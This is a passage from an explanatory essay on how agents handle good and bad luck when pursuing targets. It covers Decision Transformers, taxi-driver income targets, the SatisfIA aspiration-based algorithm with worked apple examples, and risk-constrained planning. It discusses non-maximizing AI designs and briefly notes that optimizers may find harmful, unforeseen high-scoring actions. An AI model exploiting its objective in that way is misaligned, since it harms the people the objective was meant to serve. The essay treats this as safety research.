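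One of Yang and colleagues' tests has two options. The better one succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, while the worse one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Both options are therefore equally common among the successful runs, so an agent that imitates those runs picks each option half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases. Their method came close to 90%, the best possible success rate.

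Such examples made return-to-go look unsuitable wherever chance matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) that the approach finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness. Russo (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proving that an agent that exactly imitates successful runs never succeeds less often than the agents it learned from. But it may hardly improve on them. If two equally common options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

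The guarantee holds only if the criterion for selecting runs matches the real goal. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options: 99 had volatile results averaging about 0.5, and one had steady results averaging 0.9. Imitating runs that scored above a moderately high threshold favoured the steady option, but raising the threshold further favoured the volatile options, because only they sometimes produced results that high.

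An agent that imitates past runs to reach its remaining target may start to gamble after a shortfall, even though nobody designed it to chase losses. It still needs a large amount but has fewer rounds left, and the past runs that collected that much in so little time may mostly have been lucky gambles.

Other researchers found that the network often ignores its request. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) traced this to how little attention the network gives to the return, and changed the design so that every action depends on the return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested both designs by requesting a range of scores from simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The original Decision Transformer typically missed the requested score by 21 points, and the redesigned version by 19.

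Two methods that train the network to prefer high-value actions were good at scoring high but missed the requested scores by 33 and 34 points. Yang and Zhang reduced the miss to 9 points by penalizing the network whenever a higher request led to a worse action, or a lower request to a better one. The standard versions of these robot tasks involve little or no chance, so bad luck can't explain the misses. The agents had a correct record of how much remained to be scored but didn't act on it.

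### How long to keep an account open

So far the account has covered five rounds, but someone has to choose its length. A *narrow* account covers a short period, such as a day, and a *wide* one covers a longer period, such as a month. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether a deficit in one year must be repaid later.

A wide account lets good and bad luck cancel out. *Goals and Psychological Accounting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2011) illustrates this with a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Someone who feels losses 2.5 times as strongly as gains values one toss at ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 and declines it. If the same person judges only the combined result of two tosses, they value the pair at ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25 and accept.

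But a wide account also makes it easier to put off work. A student with a weekly goal can skip Monday and promise to study more on Tuesday. In Koch and Nafziger's model, people give extra weight to the present, so on Tuesday they may want to postpone again. A daily goal removes this excuse, because extra work on Tuesday can't make up for missing Monday's goal.

In this theoretical model, the problem arises only if the person still counts Monday's shortfall on Tuesday. It also affects people with mild self-control problems more than those with severe ones, who struggle to reach even Tuesday's original goal and so can't plausibly count on doing extra. Koch and Nafziger predict that people will set daily goals for routine work and longer-term goals for work with very uncertain results, such as research or writing.

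### Do taxi drivers stop when they have earned enough?

Taxi drivers who choose their own hours are a natural test. A driver with a daily income target compensates fully within the day, by going home early after good hours, but not at all between days. The driver may therefore work longer than necessary for the same income. Suppose a driver earns $24 an hour on a good day and $16 on a slow one, and stops each day at $192. That takes 8 hours on the good day and 12 on the slow one, or 20 hours for $384. With a two-day account, the driver could work 12 hours on the good day and 6 on the slow one, and earn the same $384 in 18 hours.

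*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) reports signs of daily targets in three sets of trip records. The estimated *wage elasticity* of hours, the percentage by which hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1%, was significantly negative in two of the three sets and averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers. A strict daily target would produce an elasticity of −1, because a driver whose hourly earnings rose by 1% would work about 1% less and take home the same amount.

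Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing income by hours, so a record that overstates the hours also understates hourly earnings. This makes it look as if drivers work longer when pay is low. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, instead asked what makes a driver stop working after a given trip. In records from 21 drivers, the decision depended mainly on the hours worked so far, and income so far had no clear effect. Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, later used data on all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when earnings were high. Only about an eighth of the variation in earnings was unexpected, so a target based on expectations could have little effect on hours.

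Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalysed Farber's earlier data in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*. They assumed that drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect. On an unexpectedly good day, a driver reaches the income target first and keeps working until the hours target. On a bad day, the driver reaches the hours target first and keeps working until the income target. An analysis that lumps all days together can therefore miss the effect of income.

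Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than earnings from earlier in the shift. They attribute this to a target that adjusts with a delay. A driver who does well in the morning comes to expect a better day, so by evening the morning's windfall no longer feels like a surplus.

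The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed daily target for drivers in general. The later findings fit better with partial compensation, in which the effect of a windfall fades after a few hours. Whether this is a mistake depends on the driver's goal. Stopping early on good days makes sense for someone who needs a certain sum by tonight, but it lowers average hourly earnings for someone who wants to earn as much as possible per hour of work.

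### Shortfalls from slackness

A shortfall can also arise because the agent didn't try hard enough. This isn't luck in the sense used here, since the agent could expect to receive little from its choice. Suppose it planned to intend 3 in the first round but may have intended only 1. The table shows both records afterwards, with a promised amount that depends on the agent's own choices but not on luck.

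| First round | Remaining target | Promised amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended 3, received 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Intended 1, received 2 | 13 | 14 |
| Intended 1, received 0 | 15 | 14 |

The remaining target depends only on what the agent received, so a low receipt has the same effect whether slackness or bad luck caused it. The promised amount instead falls by what the agent could expect from its choice. If the agent chose an option with an expected receipt of 1, it still owes 14 of the 15 promised units, even if it was lucky and received 2. The original plan would have promised 12 at this point, but an agent that slacked off and then went back to that plan would have an expected total of only 13.

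What the agent should record as still to be done depends on its goal. If the average expected at the start has to be 15, the agent must make up for slackness but may ignore bad luck. If it has to finish close to 15 or with at least 15, a missing unit matters equally whether slackness or bad luck caused it. If the goal applies to each round separately, the agent can't make up for either.

Telling bad luck from laziness requires a good estimate of each choice's expected result. Someone who sees only that the agent received 2 can't tell which was responsible, and a lazy person has a motive to blame luck. Tracking the remaining target avoids that argument, but it also lets an agent plan to slack off now and catch up later.

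One way to limit this is to keep separate accounts for effort and results. For example, Koch and Nafziger note that diet programmes often set a daily goal for what people eat but recommend weighing only once a week. People can largely control what they eat, so a daily goal leaves little room for excuses, while weight fluctuates from day to day for reasons they can't control.

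## Agents that keep the expected total on target

To keep its promise, an agent needs a way to choose actions that yield the promised amount on average, and a way to set the next amount once it sees how chance turned out. SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, developed an algorithm that does both. In its designs, the promised amount is the agent's current aspiration, such as 2.5 apples on average.

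According to the project's overview, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, the agent updates its aspiration in response to "good or bad luck", among other things. The basic algorithm responds to luck only when it changes what the agent can still get, so it does not compensate for luck that only changes what the agent already has.

### How the agent chooses

Before it acts, the agent works out the least and the most it could expect to collect from every state s. It finds the lower figure, V_min(s), by imagining that it always acts to collect as little as possible, and the upper figure, V_max(s), by imagining the opposite. The range between them is the state's *feasibility interval*. Each action a has an interval too, from Q_min(s, a) to Q_max(s, a), which covers what the agent could expect if it took that action now and went to either extreme afterwards. The agent calculates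 all these figures backwards from the end of the task:

Q_max(s, a) = expected value of (next receipt + V_max(next state))

V_max(s) = the largest Q_max(s, a) among the available actions

The lower figures come from the same calculation, using the smallest values instead of the largest. In the five-round task, the interval at the start runs from 0 to 30. If the agent intends 3 in the first round, that action's interval runs from 3 to 27.

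The algorithm in *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* then repeats these steps, where A(s) is the agent's aspiration in state s:

1. For every action, the agent sets an *action-aspiration* A(s, a), which is the value in the action's interval that lies closest to A(s).
2. It picks two candidate actions: a⁻, whose action-aspiration is no higher than A(s), and a⁺, whose action-aspiration is no lower.
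3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = (A(s) − A(s, a⁻)) / (A(s, a⁺) − A(s, a⁻)), and otherwise takes a⁻. If the two action-aspirations are equal, any probability will do.
4. It works out where the action-aspiration lies in the interval of the action it took: λ = (A(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)). A λ of 0 is the bottom of the interval and a λ of 1 is the top.
5. It observes the new state s′ and takes the same relative position there: A(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ × (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

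In step 2, the agent may choose the candidates by any method, and the project's goal is to use this freedom to make the agent safer.

An action whose interval doesn't contain the aspiration can lead to extreme behaviour. Suppose the agent in the five-round task aspires to 28 and intends 3 in the first round. It can then expect at most 27, so λ is 1 and it has to intend 6 in every remaining round. The designer can make this behaviour less extreme by building the intervals from two less extreme policies, such as intending 2 throughout and intending 4 throughout. The highest aspiration is then 20, which the agent can meet with an average of 4 a round.

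### Why the expected total equals the target

The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing is left to collect and the aspiration is 0. Suppose the agent meets its aspiration on average in every state that could come next. If it takes action a now, it can expect to collect:

expected value of (receipt + A(s′))

= (1 − λ) × expected value of (receipt + V_min(s′)) + λ × expected value of (receipt + V_max(s′))

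= (1 − λ) × Q_min(s, a) + λ × Q_max(s, a)

= A(s, a)

This works because the agent uses the same λ in every state that could follow. The random choice in step 3 then makes the two action-aspirations average exactly A(s). So if the agent meets its aspirations in all later states, it also meets its aspiration in the current state, and repeating the argument extends this back to the first state. The proof requires that the task is sure to end, that the agent's model of the odds is correct, and that the initial aspiration is within the feasibility interval.

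None of the five steps uses the number of apples the agent actually receives, so the agent can keep its expected total on target without counting them. It does need to know which state it has reached.

### Taking the bus to the market

The same post applies the algorithm to a shopping trip. An AI butler can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples.

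| Option | Least it can expect | Most it can expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The butler's aspiration is 2.5 apples. This lies within the bus's interval, which runs from 2 to 4, so if the butler picks the bus as one of its candidates, it takes the bus for certain. The aspiration is a quarter of the way along that interval, so λ is 1/4. At the market, where the interval runs from 3 to 6, the butler aims for 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75 apples. It gets this average by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, the butler gets nothing.

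2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5

Like the agent in the rich valley, the butler has to take more on the lucky branch to make up for the unlucky one. That is why its expected total once it reaches the market is 3.75, even though it was meant to bring home 2.5 and the nearest amount it can buy is 3. If it always bought 3, its expected total at the start would be only 2/3 × 3 = 2.

This is a kind of compensation, but for bad luck that could have happened and didn't. The butler that reaches the market has had good luck, and its aspiration rises from 2.5 to 3.75.

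The butler could also have picked walking and staying at home as its candidates. It would then walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack. The expected total is again 2.5, but the results scatter much less:

| Candidates | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |

### What the agent does after a windfall

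Step 5 is equivalent to A(s′) = (1 − λ) × V_min(s′) + λ × V_max(s′). Luck therefore affects the new aspiration only if it changes the feasibility interval.

If chance plays no part, each action leads to one known receipt and one known state. The action's interval is then the next state's interval plus the receipt, and the formula reduces to:

A(s′) = A(s, a) − receipt

In a world without chance, the agent subtracts exactly what it received from its aspiration, so the aspiration equals the remaining target, but there is no luck to compensate for.

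Now suppose the receipt is random but has no effect on what the agent can do later, as in the five-round task. The interval for the next state is the same whatever the agent received, so the formula becomes:

A(s′) = A(s, a) − expected receipt

In the five-round task, the aspiration therefore falls each round by the amount the agent intended to gain, so the agent ignores luck but makes up for having aimed low earlier. Adding the running total to the state wouldn't change this, because the intervals cover only what is still to come.

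The results are stranger when a windfall uses up part of the supply. Suppose a tree has 6 apples, and overnight the wind drops either 1 or 3 of them into the agent's basket, with equal probability. The next day the agent can pick as many of the rest as it likes, so its expected total can be anywhere from 2 to 6 apples. The table shows what the algorithm does with three aspirations.

| Aspiration | λ | Picks on average after 1 fell | Picks on average after 3 fell | Expected totals |
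| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 or 3.75 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 or 4.5 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 4.75 or 5.25 |

The agent compensates for a quarter of its luck when its aspiration is 3 apples, half when it is 4 and three-quarters when it is 5. Nobody would choose this pattern on purpose, because the share depends on how high the aspiration lies in the feasible range, which has nothing to do with how much the household minds a surplus or a shortage.

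If good luck opens up better options, as when the bus is on time, the aspiration rises. So the same formula can lead an agent to ignore luck, offset it or reinforce it, depending on the environment. This is acceptable if the goal applies only to the average expected at the start, because all three responses meet it. But the resulting behaviour doesn't reflect a considered view about luck.

### Subtracting receipts where possible

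The guarantee still holds if the agent changes its relative position, for example to compensate for earlier luck. In the general scheme of Dima and colleagues, the agent can choose any feasible aspirations for the possible next states, as long as the aspirations satisfy the promise-keeping condition.

Under one such rule, the agent aims for the same total c in every branch. After each receipt, it subtracts the receipt from c and aims for the remainder, or for the nearest feasible value if the remainder lies outside the new feasibility interval. The agent chooses c beforehand so that the expected total equals the target. A suitable c always exists because raising c moves the expected total continuously from the lowest feasible value to the highest.

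In the tree example with an aspiration of 4, c is 4. The agent picks 3 apples if 1 fell and 1 apple if 3 fell, so it always ends up with exactly 4. In the five-round task, the rule amounts to full compensation, which can cut the variance from 5 to 1.

The result for the bus trip is the same as before. Subtracting can't produce apples when the market is closed, so c has to be 3.75. Any method that meets the guarantee must aim for 3.75 at the market once the butler has taken the bus.

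An agent that always subtracts what it has received from its target, without looking ahead, can miss that target. The SatisfIA group gives an example in which an agent aims for an average total of 10. Half the time, its first action brings 15, and it can't return the extra 5. The other half of the time, it receives 1 and then collects the missing 9. Its expected total is therefore 12.5. To average 10, it would have had to stop at a total of 5 whenever it first received 1.

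So a compensating agent has to consider every possible next state before it can set its aspiration for any of them, whereas an agent that keeps its relative position needs only the interval of the state it has reached. Dima and colleagues use a rule that also has this advantage, and point out that it saves computing time.

But keeping the relative position requires accurate intervals. In earlier experiments, the group's agents had to learn the intervals by trial and error, and they did better when they subtracted what they received. This is a practical reason to count the apples, because an agent with bad estimates can still notice that it has collected too much and stop. An agent that relies only on its relative position carries the error into the next aspiration.

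A range for the expected total gives the agent some room to compensate. In Dima and colleagues' algorithm, the agent shifts the whole range from state to state and shrinks it only if it no longer fits. Suppose the five-round agent's expected total may be anywhere from 14 to 16, and it intends 3 in each of the first four rounds. Its range for the last round is then 2 to 4, regardless of luck. It may intend 2 if it has had windfalls and 4 if it has had shortfalls, so it can offset up to 1 unit. The goal doesn't require this, but a designer could add it as a preference.

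The same method works for several quantities at once. If the agent has to track both apples and money, the designer picks three reference policies instead of two. The expected results of these policies form a triangle, and the agent carries its relative position in the triangle from one state to the next.

### Luck from the agent's own coin tosses

The agent itself adds some of the randomness, because it may choose randomly between two actions. In step 1, the agent changes its aspiration for an action only if that action makes the aspiration infeasible. The group considered having the agent also keep its relative position when moving from the state's interval to the action's interval, but rejected this because of the following example.

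An agent can buy 0 or 1 apple a day for two days and wants 1 in total. Its interval at the start is 0 to 2, so its aspiration is in the middle. The interval is 0 to 1 if it buys nothing on the first day and 1 to 2 if it buys an apple. The rejected rule sets the action-aspirations to the middle of these intervals, 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. On the second day its aspiration is 0.5 whichever action it took, so it again chooses each action with probability 1/2. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

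Under the actual algorithm, both actions have an action-aspiration of 1, because 1 is feasible after either of them. The agent's aspiration for the second day is 0 if it buys an apple on the first day and 1 if it doesn't, so it always goes home with exactly 1 apple.

The algorithm therefore corrects for the agent's own coin toss when both outcomes leave the aspiration feasible, but not for a random receipt that leaves the agent's options unchanged. For someone who wants 1 apple, it makes no difference whether the coin or the weather caused the error. The algorithm treats them differently for a technical reason. The agent sets an aspiration for each action before it tosses the coin, and it can easily keep these aspirations equal. Doing the same for the weather would take the extra calculation described above.

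### Fourteen apples in a week

An agent with a fixed total has to decide when to do the work, even when luck plays no part. The SatisfIA group considers an agent that has seven days to bring home 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to 6 a day. At first it can do almost anything, because it can correct the total later. The group tried two simple criteria for steering the agent away from extreme actions.

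One criterion keeps the aspiration near the middle of the chosen action's interval, by minimizing 4 × (λ − 1/2)². The other applies the same formula to the day's harvest, so that the agent prefers harvests near the middle of the range from −6 to 6. Both sound moderate, but the agent goes to extremes under either of them:

| Criterion | Apples harvested each day |
| --- | --- |
| Aspiration near the middle | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
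| Harvest near the middle | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Equal shares, for comparison | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, its final total can still be anywhere from a − 36 to a + 36. The middle of this range is a, which is closest to 14 when a is 6. Under the first criterion, the agent therefore rushes to finish early. Under the second criterion, harvesting nothing always looks best, so the agent delays harvesting until it has no choice. It must then harvest at least 2 apples on the fifth day and 6 on each of the last two days.

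Combining the criteria doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent that adds the squared distances from the two middles harvests 6, 4, 2 and 1 apples, then one more later. If it first scales both criteria from 0 to 1, it harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, then 4 and 5 in either order. Neither agent finds the obvious plan of 2 apples a day, because both criteria apply only to the next step.

Putting work off is worse when luck matters. An agent that has to harvest 6 apples on each of the last two days has no spare capacity, so it can't make up for a shortfall on the sixth day, even if its rule is to compensate. The agent that rushes has 14 apples after three days and could use the remaining four days to correct errors. Designers who want an agent to compensate have a reason to have it work early, or at least steadily, though an early rush is also an extreme action.

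### Why not just minimize the variance?

If two policies have the same expected total, the one with the smaller variance seems better for someone who wants a particular amount. Dima and colleagues show how an agent could calculate the variance. It needs M, the expected square of the amount still to come, which it can work out backwards:

M(s, a) = expected value of (receipt² + 2 × receipt × expected later amount + M(next state))

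The variance of the amount still to come is its expected square, M, minus the square of its expected value. M depends on everything the agent will do later, so the agent has to know its future policy before it can compare the actions available now.

The group also proposed a criterion that is easier to compute: the squared difference between the action-aspiration and the current aspiration, divided by the squared width of the state's interval. It is meant to reduce scatter by keeping the agent close to its aspiration, but it can fail. In the shopping example, the score is 0 for the bus, about 0.007 for walking and about 0.17 for staying at home. An agent that minimizes this score takes the bus, which has more than three times the variance of choosing between walking and staying at home. The criterion includes the scatter that the agent's own choice creates, but not the risk that the bus will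 be late.

The group has two objections to minimizing variance, which would hold even if variance could be measured perfectly. First, there may be only a few low-variance actions, especially near the end of a task, when perhaps one action or none can exactly make up for earlier errors. An agent restricted to those actions has little freedom to avoid dangerous ones. Second, minimizing variance would remove most of the randomness from the agent's behaviour, and many members of the group feel that randomness makes an agent safer.

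Dima and colleagues support this intuition by arguing that an action chosen at random from those that meet the goal "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". An optimizer searches for unusual actions, and some of them may score well for reasons that the designer didn't foresee. The argument resembles the case for *quantilizers*, agents that choose at random from the best-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions.

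The argument works only if harmful ways of reaching the goal are rare. If a tenth of the suitable plans would do serious damage, an agent that picks one at random will do so a tenth of the time. Random choice also doesn't prevent extreme actions late in a task. In the fourteen-apples example, a run of random harvests and meals can leave the agent needing 6 apples a day at the end.

The group therefore combines randomness with explicit safety criteria. For example, Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make events very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. The agent gives each action a combined penalty g and draws candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × g). If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the agent draws the lowest-penalty action more often. The expected total stays on target for any β because the agent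 adjusts the probability p to the candidates it has drawn.

The penalty can include variance. A designer who cares a lot about the actual total can give variance more weight, which will tend to make the agent compensate more if its rule for updating aspirations allows that. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the right weights are a matter of judgement. The examples of the bus and the fourteen apples suggest that the criteria need to cover more than one step ahead.

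### What the group did next

Heitzig's last online post on aspiration-based designs dates from July 2024. Heitzig has since worked on agents that maximize a quantity, but only softly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI system that increases people's power, measured roughly by how many different goals people could achieve.

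*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later version, derives the measure from a list of axioms. The system chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the expected long-term human power after the action, measured in bits. With β at 1, an action that is one bit better is twice as likely. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the system's model may be wrong and the measure may leave out important aspects of power, which a full maximizer could push to undesirable levels. This is much the same argument for randomness as before, applied to a goal without an upper limit.

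Such a system doesn't compensate for earlier luck. One of the axioms requires that if two possible futures follow the same past, that past doesn't affect which ranks higher. If people had more power than usual last year, the system has no reason to give them less this year.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a bounded alternative, in which the system pursues some other goal but must not let human power fall below its initial level. They warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. Bad luck could be enough to make it impossible. If a disaster pushed human power below that level and no available action could restore it, the system would miss its bound whatever it did and would need a further rule for what to aim at.

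## Plans that no longer look best halfway through

The butler that should bring home 2.5 apples on average has to aim for 3.75 once it reaches the market. If it applied its instruction afresh at the market, it would buy 3, the amount on sale closest to 2.5. Its original plan now looks wrong, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened. The same can happen with any goal that limits an average over several branches, because the agent is on only one of them when it acts.

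### A limit that holds only on average

The standard example comes from *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996). An agent ends up in one of three places and stays there forever. In each place, it receives a fixed reward per step and spends some of its time in bad states.

| Place | Pay per step | Time in bad states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | 20% |
| 2 | $10 | 5% |
| 3 | $20 | 10% |

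Half the time, chance sends the agent straight to place 1. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where it chooses between places 2 and 3. It wants as much money as possible, but its expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Calculated from the start, the two plans give:

Choose place 2: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

Choose place 3: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

Only the first plan meets the limit, so it is the best. But at the junction, the agent knows it has escaped place 1. Place 3 yields twice as much as place 2, and its 10% is below the limit of 12.5%. An agent that started at the junction with the same instruction would choose place 3.

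The example violates *Bellman's principle*, the rule that the rest of a best plan is still a best plan from whatever point the agent has reached. Planning backwards from the last round relies on this principle. The principle fails here because the limit applies to an average that includes place 1, which the agent can no longer reach from the junction.

### Changing the limit on the way

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, rescue a form of the principle by giving the agent a new limit at the junction. Place 1 uses up 0.5 × 20%, or 10 percentage points, of the 12.5 allowed. That leaves 2.5 points for the junction, which the agent reaches half the time:

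new limit = (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5 = 5%

With a limit of 5%, place 2 is the only permitted choice, so the original plan is still the best. Chong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an adjusted limit exists for every state the plan can lead to.

The new limit works like a promised amount, but for risk, since the 20% in place 1 and the 5% at the junction average 12.5%. Chong and colleagues describe the difference between 12.5% and 5% as the part of the limit that the agent has "spent" on the way. But the agent at the junction hasn't been in any bad states. It faces a stricter limit because it was lucky, and that part of the limit was assigned to a branch that didn't happen.

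The proof also uses a price for bad time, which the agent subtracts from its pay. If each percentage point costs $2.50, place 2 is worth $10 − $12.50 = −$2.50 per step and place 3 is worth $20 − $25 = −$5. The agent then prefers place 2 both at the start and at the junction, without adjusting anything. Any price above $2 has this effect. However, someone has to calculate the price from the original limit and odds. An agent that recalculated it at the junction would find that the limit no longer restricts it and would set the price at zero.

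An obvious objection is that a safety guarantee shouldn't depend on what might have happened earlier. Chong and colleagues take it seriously, and illustrate it with a lottery. A person wants as much enjoyment as possible, but the chance of going broke before retirement must not exceed 30%. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, work through a version with these figures:

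| Lottery result | If careful | If extravagant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins (10%) | Enjoyment 30, 5% risk | Enjoyment 50, 100% risk |
| Loses (90%) | Enjoyment 10, 20% risk | Enjoyment 20, 40% risk |

Being extravagant after losing would break the 30% limit, because 0.9 × 40% is already 36%. Being extravagant only after winning carries a total risk of 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is allowed, and it raises average enjoyment from 12 to 14. So if the person can't toss a coin to decide, this is the best plan, even though a winner who follows it is certain to go broke. The adjusted limit after a win is (30% − 0.9 × 20%) / 0.1 = 120%, so the winner may take any risk. This is because winning was so unlikely that the risk taken afterwards hardly affects the average.

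In Chow and Pavone's method, the agent records its remaining risk limit and updates it at each new state. The new limit is the plan's risk from that state onward plus the slack the plan had at the start. Being careful after either a win or a loss carries a total risk of 18.5%, leaving 11.5 points of slack. The limit becomes 16.5% after a win and 31.5% after a loss, and being careful is the best choice under both limits.

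They present this as the best plan, but they overlook the plan that squanders only after a win, which meets the 30% limit and gives more enjoyment. So a plan can look best at every later point, judged by its own updated limits, without having been the best plan at the start.

Whether a changing limit is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. A company that runs thousands of independent machines may only care that they spend at most 12.5% of their time in bad states overall, so it can let some machines run more risk than others. But a passenger who was promised a 30% limit does not benefit from passengers on other branches being safer.

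### Limits that must hold on every path

Haviv proposed a different kind of limit that must hold on every path the agent might take, not just on average. In the lottery example, this rules out squandering the winnings, whatever the odds of winning. The person is careful whether they win or lose and has no reason to change the plan later.

But a limit on every path may be impossible to meet. In the example with three places, the agent has a 50% chance of landing in place 1, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, so no plan keeps every path below 12.5%. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only where the agent's decisions make a difference, which here means places 2 and 3. The agent can then choose place 3 from the start and stick to it. This makes the plan consistent, but the average share of bad time is 15%, which is too high for anyone who needs an average of 12.5%.

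According to *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015), a limit avoids the problem if a plan that meets it now will certainly still meet it later. Guaranteed minimums and maximums have this property. For example, if the five-round agent has a plan that is sure to bring at least 15 units, the plan is still sure to do so after any run of luck. Limits on an expected total, a variance or the probability of failure generally don't have this property. For example, a plan that starts with a 5% chance of failure can have a 30% chance after a bad start.

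The agent's objective must also stay consistent over time. Osogami and Morimura point out that maximizing the expected value of a function of the total is generally consistent in this way, as long as the agent keeps track of its running total. The closest-total goal is one such objective, so an agent that compensates for earlier luck because of that goal will still prefer its original plan halfway through.

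### Replan, foresee or commit

An agent whose plan won't look best later can respond in three ways, which economists usually trace to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz considered a person who spreads consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further away. Such a person keeps agreeing with the original plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate, like a sum discounted at a fixed rate of interest. Otherwise the person may:

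- *replan*, choosing whatever looks best at each moment without noticing that the plan will change again;
- *commit*, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast;
- *foresee*, by treating future disobedience as a fact and choosing the best plan among those that the person will actually carry out.

Strotz's model leaves out chance, and the conflict in it comes entirely from the passing of time. In the examples here, the conflict comes from learning which branch has occurred, but the agent can respond in the same three ways. *Foresee* amounts to a game between the agent's present and later selves. *Who Are I* (2021), which reviews this literature, calls *Foresee* rational when the agent expects the conflict and has no useful way to commit.

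Osogami and Morimura give an example in which replanning is certain to make things worse. A traveller wants the shortest average journey, but the variance of the total time must not exceed 360 min². There is a 20% chance that traffic is busy, and the traveller finds out only on reaching one of two junctions, north or south, each 10 minutes from home.

From the north junction, the rest of the journey takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. From the south junction, the traveller can cross to the north junction in 5 minutes or take a direct road. The direct road takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it has an 80% chance of taking 70 minutes and a 20% chance of taking 150.

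The best plan from home is to go to the south junction, then cross to the north if traffic is normal or take the direct road if it is busy. This plan has a variance of 358.5, just within the limit. But a traveller who reaches the south junction in busy traffic and recalculates finds that the direct road has a variance of 1,024, which is over the limit (as is the 1,124 that Osogami and Morimura print). Crossing to the north takes 115 minutes for certain, so its variance is zero and it is now the only option within the limit.

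A traveller who replans will therefore cross to the north whatever the traffic. Going straight to the north junction would always have been 5 minutes faster.

| Response | Normal traffic | Busy traffic | Average | Variance from home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | 65 min | 80 or 160 min | 71.2 min | 358.5 |
| Foresee | 60 min | 120 min | 72 min | 576 |
| Replan | 65 min | 125 min | 77 min | 576 |

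A traveller who foresees the change of mind knows that going south means crossing to the north anyway, so goes north directly. This saves 5 minutes but breaks the limit, because no plan that the traveller would actually follow has a variance below 360. Requiring the limit to hold at every junction as well as at home doesn't help, because none of the five possible plans would meet that requirement.

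The trouble also arises with measures of risk other than variance. Osogami and Morimura find the same detour when the traveller has no limit but wants to minimize the average time of the slowest 20% of journeys.

Agents that learn by trial and error can get stuck in a similar conflict. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives the example of an agent that wants to finish quickly, with at most an 85% chance of failure. It can go left, which is quicker but riskier, or right, and it may return to the same spot and have to choose again. Going left once and right ever after has an 82% chance of failure, so going left looks acceptable. But the agent will reason the same way each time it returns, and always going left has an 89% chance of failure. With a simple learning method, the agent switches to left, finds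 it too risky, switches back to right, finds that left looks acceptable again, and never settles. Lee and colleagues propose ruling out an action once it has failed a check, which makes the agent settle on going right.

### The investor who wants a high average and little scatter

The three responses lead to very different treatment of earlier luck in a classic investment problem. An investor has 100 and a horizon of ten years. Shares return 4 percentage points a year more than the bank on average, with a standard deviation of 20% a year, and the bank pays no interest. The investor can trade at any moment and can borrow. The goal is to maximize:

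average final wealth − (k/2) × variance of final wealth

Here k measures the dislike of variance, and in this example it is 0.025. Let m be the extra return on shares divided by the variance of their return. In the example, m is 0.04 / 0.2² = 1. If r is the bank's interest rate and τ is the time left, an investor who commits to the best initial plan always holds:

amount in shares = m × (target × e^(−rτ) − current wealth)

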